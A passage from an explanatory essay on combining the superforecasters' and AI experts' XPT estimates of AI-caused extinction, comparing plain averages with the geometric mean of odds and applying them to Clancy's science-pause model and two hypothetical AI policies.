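More of the XPT's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Either answer would be evidence about AI's abilities. Questions on labour-force participation in OECD countries and on software's share of US GDP may be better evidence of how quickly people hand work over to AI, which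 is closer to what the two groups disagree about.

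## Averaging the two estimates, weighting them or reporting both

Neither group is qualified enough to justify ignoring the other, so many readers will want to combine 0.38% and 3% into one figure. Combining probabilities by a fixed rule is called pooling, the subject of Elkin and Pettigrew's book *Opinion Pooling*. Common pooling rules give quite different answers when one estimate is eight times the other.

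### Two kinds of average

The simplest rule adds the two probabilities and halves the total, which gives 1.69%.

The main alternative works with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 0.38% means odds of 1 to 262, and 3% means odds of 1 to 32.3. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and the square root of 262 × 32.3 is about 92. Odds of 1 to 92 correspond to a probability of 1.07%. (Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result, so some people call this rule "averaging log odds".)

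Either rule can give one group more weight than the other.

| Weight on superforecasters / AI experts | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 0.90% | 0.58% |
| 50 / 50 | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 20 / 80 | 2.48% | 1.99% |

The larger number dominates an arithmetic mean. At equal weights, the experts' figure contributes 1.5 of the 1.69 percentage points. Giving the superforecasters four times as much weight still produces a mean more than twice their figure. The equally weighted geometric mean differs from both estimates by the same ratio, so it is almost three times the superforecasters' figure and a little over a third of the experts'.

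The choice of averaging rule matters more the further apart the two estimates are. The medians for extinction by 2030 were 0.0001% and 0.02%. Their plain average is 0.01%, about seven times the 0.0014% given by the geometric mean of odds.

### Sevilla's case for the geometric mean of odds

Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who has written about forecasting methods, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default way to combine forecasts, partly because it has outperformed both the plain average and the median. It did so in a test with 1,300 forecasters and 69 questions on geopolitics, and by small margins on about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

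These tests say little about extinction. The Metaculus comparison used probabilities between 1% and 99%, so it couldn't have included a forecast of 0.38%.

Sevilla's other main argument is that a pooling rule looks faulty if its answer depends on whether the reader pools the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both groups learn something that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. Each group should multiply its odds by ten, which takes the superforecasters to 3.7% and the experts to 23.6%. The geometric mean of odds is then 9.8% in either order. The plain average is 13.6% if the groups update first, but 14.7% if the reader averages first.

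However, the plain average has a good defence. The experts thought extinction more likely, so they gave a higher probability to seeing evidence of it. When that evidence arrives, they have forecast better and should get more weight. In this example their weight rises from 50% to 55%, and the reweighted average of the updated figures is 14.7%, the same as before. The inconsistency only appears if the reader keeps the weights equal after one group has forecast better.

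### The case for the plain average

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the geometric mean of odds can break the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The plain average gives each event a third, for a total of 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of only 97.5%. Scaling the figures up to total 100% would make the probability of A depend on whether anyone had asked about B and C.

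The plain average is exactly right for a reader who believes that one group's figure is roughly correct and the other's adds nothing, but can't tell which is which. Sevilla recommends it for a similar case, combining models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions.

People who prefer the geometric mean often argue that it gives extreme estimates due weight, because a careful forecaster wouldn't give a tiny probability without strong evidence. One reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a simulation where this reasoning holds. The simulated experts all watched the same process but stopped at different times. Those who watched longest tended to give the most extreme forecasts, and the geometric mean did better than the plain average.

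AI extinction probably isn't like this. According to the essay, how much evidence a forecaster needs to reach a probability depends on where they started. Someone who starts from the record of asteroids and other known threats needs far more evidence to reach 3% than to reach 0.38%. So although 0.38% is the more extreme estimate, it isn't necessarily based on more information.

For a decision, the plain average usually makes more sense than the geometric mean of odds. Suppose a hotel guest asks two equally trusted surveyors whether the building will collapse tonight, and one says 10% while the other says one in a billion. If there is an even chance that the first surveyor is right, the guest faces a 5% risk of being crushed, which matches the plain average. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 95,000, which would make it seem safe to stay.

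### Should the two groups get equal weight?

The choice of weights can matter more than the choice of averaging rule. In the Metaculus comparison, a plain average that gave recent forecasts more weight beat a geometric mean that weighted all forecasts equally. In the table above, moving the weights from 80/20 to 20/80 changes the plain average by 1.57 percentage points, while switching rules at equal weights changes the combined estimate by 0.62 points.

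Philosophers who defend the equal-weight view argue for splitting the difference between people who are equally reliable. Suppose two friends with the same record at mental arithmetic each work out an equal share of a restaurant bill, and one gets £18 while the other gets £21. Neither had reason beforehand to think they were more likely to be right if they disagreed, and the disagreement itself gives them none, so each should take the other's answer as seriously as their own. Critics reply that a friend who did the sum correctly has better grounds than one who made a mistake. Even if that is true, a stranger who saw neither calculation can't use it to choose between the answers.

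A layperson comparing the XPT's medians is in the stranger's position, except that the friends have records on the same task, while the Forecasting Research Institute recruited its two groups for different kinds of knowledge. Nobody has counted how often either group is right about dangers like this one, so the layperson can say at most that they don't know which group is more reliable, not that the two are equally reliable.

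A reader can justify starting at 50/50 because two forecasters have equally good records or because the reader doesn't know which forecaster is better. If both have answered a thousand similar questions equally well, one more result should hardly change their weights. But a few good tests could justify moving a long way from 50/50 if the reader chose it out of ignorance.

The groups have different strengths, which is also a reason not to use a single weight for the whole question. Following the AI experts only on the steps that depend on knowledge of AI gives an estimate of roughly 0.76% to 1.5%. That range is similar to the averages, but the reader has a reason for choosing which group to follow at each step.

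The weights should not depend on the size of each group. Counting all 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts equally would give the superforecasters 75% of the weight just because more of them took part. Members of a group tend to share errors, so the extra people add much less information than they would if their errors were independent.

The equal-weight view doesn't settle which average to take either. Both 1.69% and 1.07% treat the two groups equally.

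### What a median hides

Both figures are already pooled from individual forecasts, and the disagreement within each group is much larger than the gap between the two figures. Among tournament participants who gave an answer above zero, the middle 90% put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 between about one in a million and 37%, a roughly 400,000-fold range. The highest answer was about 92%.

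Seven people, six of them superforecasters, gave a probability of exactly zero. They probably meant "too small to bother with", but a single zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero regardless of the other answers. Anyone who applies that mean to individual answers has to drop the zeros or replace them with a small number, and the choice of number affects the result.

The plain average has the opposite weakness. If five experts give 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 50%, their median is 3% and their geometric mean of odds is 3.1%, but their plain average is 12.8%. The 50% estimate alone contributes 10 percentage points of that average.

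Real surveys show the same pattern. Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers found a median of 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* gives the mean as 16.2%.

The XPT experts' mean must also have been higher than their median of 3%. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, so even if everyone had given the lowest figure possible for their quarter of the group, the mean would have been about 3.8%.

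For the tournament as a whole, the method of combining forecasts matters at least as much as the choice of group. With forecasts of zero excluded and experts of all kinds included, the geometric mean of odds is about 0.4% and the median is about 1%. The average yearly risks in the published summary imply a plain average of between 3.5% and 9% for the whole period.

The median best shows what a typical participant thinks. It also limits the effect of careless answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking medians made the tournament's short-run forecasts more accurate. But the median is a poor guide to expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If each of the five experts above is equally likely to be right, the expected loss depends on their mean of 12.8%, and using the median of 3% would understate it by a factor of about four.

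This gives the most alarmed people a great deal of influence, and whether they deserve it depends on how they reached their figures. Leaving out the 50% answer would be reckless if the person who gave it has studied the question as carefully as the others, but if that person meant "I have no idea", the answer shouldn't determine how a government spends its money.

### The truth may lie outside both estimates

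Any average of 0.38% and 3% falls between them, but the true probability lies outside that range if both groups erred in the same direction, which Karger thinks is possible.

An average can also be wrong when both groups have reasoned well. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who start at 50%, find separate pieces of evidence against a claim and each move to 25%. Someone who knows both pieces of evidence should move to 10%, which is lower than either expert's figure.

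The same arithmetic can move the XPT's figures in either direction. Suppose both groups had started at 0.1% and each had found separate evidence of danger, which raised the superforecasters' estimate to 0.38% and the experts' to 3%. Combining the evidence would give 10.5%. If both had started at 10% and reached those same estimates through separate evidence of safety, the combined figure would be 0.11%. The tournament's participants shared their arguments for months, so their evidence wasn't separate and the correct adjustment would be much smaller. But nobody knows where they started, so we can't tell which way to adjust.

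In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger suggested that people test their decision with both figures instead of averaging them. If they would make the same decision at 0.3% and 3%, it doesn't depend on which group they trust, but if the decision changes, they should be less confident in it.

How much the gap matters depends on how the forecasts are used. If the probability is eight times as high, so is the expected damage. A government that only wants to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 below 5% needs to know whether each forecast is above or below that limit. The superforecasters' figure of about 2% already meets the target, while the experts' 12% would have to fall by more than half.

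### Clancy's study of scientific progress

Matt Clancy's research on whether faster science does more good than harm is a good example of Karger's test. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) weighs higher incomes and longer lives against the danger that new biology will let small groups engineer deadly viruses. It leaves out the dangers of AI itself, partly because companies drive most AI progress, while universities still do most of the basic research in biology.

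Clancy imagines pausing science for a year. The pause would leave people in the future slightly poorer and less healthy than otherwise, but it would delay the start of the dangerous period by a year. To estimate the danger, Clancy converts the XPT's forecasts about engineered pandemics into yearly risks.

| | Superforecasters | Biology experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra risk of death per person per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
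| Value of a dollar spent on science, if civilisation survives | 68 | 48 |
| Risk of human extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Value of the long-run future above which a pause is better | about 19,000 years | about 95 years |

The second row compares the benefit of spending a dollar on science with that of giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The last row measures the long-run future in years of wellbeing for the present world population. Both rows use Clancy's more realistic model of health.

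As long as civilisation survives, the choice of forecaster hardly matters. The experts' estimate of the risk of death is 18 times the superforecasters', but using it lowers the value of science only from 68 to 48. Science would stop being worthwhile only if the extra risk reached about 0.13% a year, more than three times the experts' estimate.

Once Clancy includes extinction, the case for the pause depends on whose estimates the reader believes. A reader who accepts the experts' figures should prefer the pause if they think the long-run future is worth more than about a century of life as it is now. With the superforecasters' figures, that threshold rises to around 19,000 years.

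Clancy gives the superforecasters a 75% chance of being right. One reason is a 2023 test of forecasts about development programmes, in which superforecasters and academics made equally good best guesses but superforecasters were better at judging the range of likely results. Clancy also gives a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already happened, and the same chance that faster science would help people defend themselves. Multiplying the 25% chance that the superforecasters are wrong by 50% twice gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction.

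Clancy acknowledges that even with only a 6% chance of being wrong, the losses in those cases could outweigh the gains in all the others. Clancy distrusts calculations so far from past experience and doesn't work out whether they would. In a rough calculation, giving the experts just 25% of the weight and the superforecasters 75% raises the average yearly risk of extinction to 0.0058%, about 36 times the superforecasters' figure. The point at which a pause becomes better then falls from 19,000 years to roughly 500. Clancy's two other doubts would raise it about fourfold, still far below 19,000.

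A reader who thinks the superforecasters are probably right can still reach a decision closer to the one the experts' figures support. This happens whenever the group the reader trusts less predicts a much larger loss.

### Two policies on AI

The same test works for AI policy. The country in the earlier example has 300 million people and values each life at $10 million, so extinction would cost it $3,000 trillion. It is now considering two policies. Safety inspections would cost $20 billion and cut the probability of extinction from AI by a hundredth of its value. Strict limits on AI development would cost $2 trillion and cut that probability by a twentieth. The table gives the expected benefit of each policy.

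| Probability of extinction | Inspections (cost $20 billion) | Strict limits (cost $2 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $114 billion | $0.57 trillion |
| 1.07% (geometric mean of odds) | $322 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 1.69% (plain average) | $507 billion | $2.5 trillion |
| 3% (AI experts) | $900 billion | $4.5 trillion |

The inspections are worth their cost if the true probability is above about 0.07%. Both groups' estimates are far higher than that, so the government can approve the inspections without deciding which group to believe.

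The strict limits are worthwhile at the experts' estimate of 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. Averaging the two doesn't settle the matter, because the limits are worthwhile at the plain average but not at the geometric mean. Reporting both estimates is honest, but the government still has to decide whether to act.

But it can work out how much it would have to trust the experts for the policy to be worthwhile. The limits break even if the probability of extinction is 1.33%. Assuming one of the two groups is right, the limits are worthwhile for anyone who thinks there is more than about a 36% chance that it is the experts. That threshold rises to about 70% if the limits would cut the risk by 3% of its value instead of 5%.
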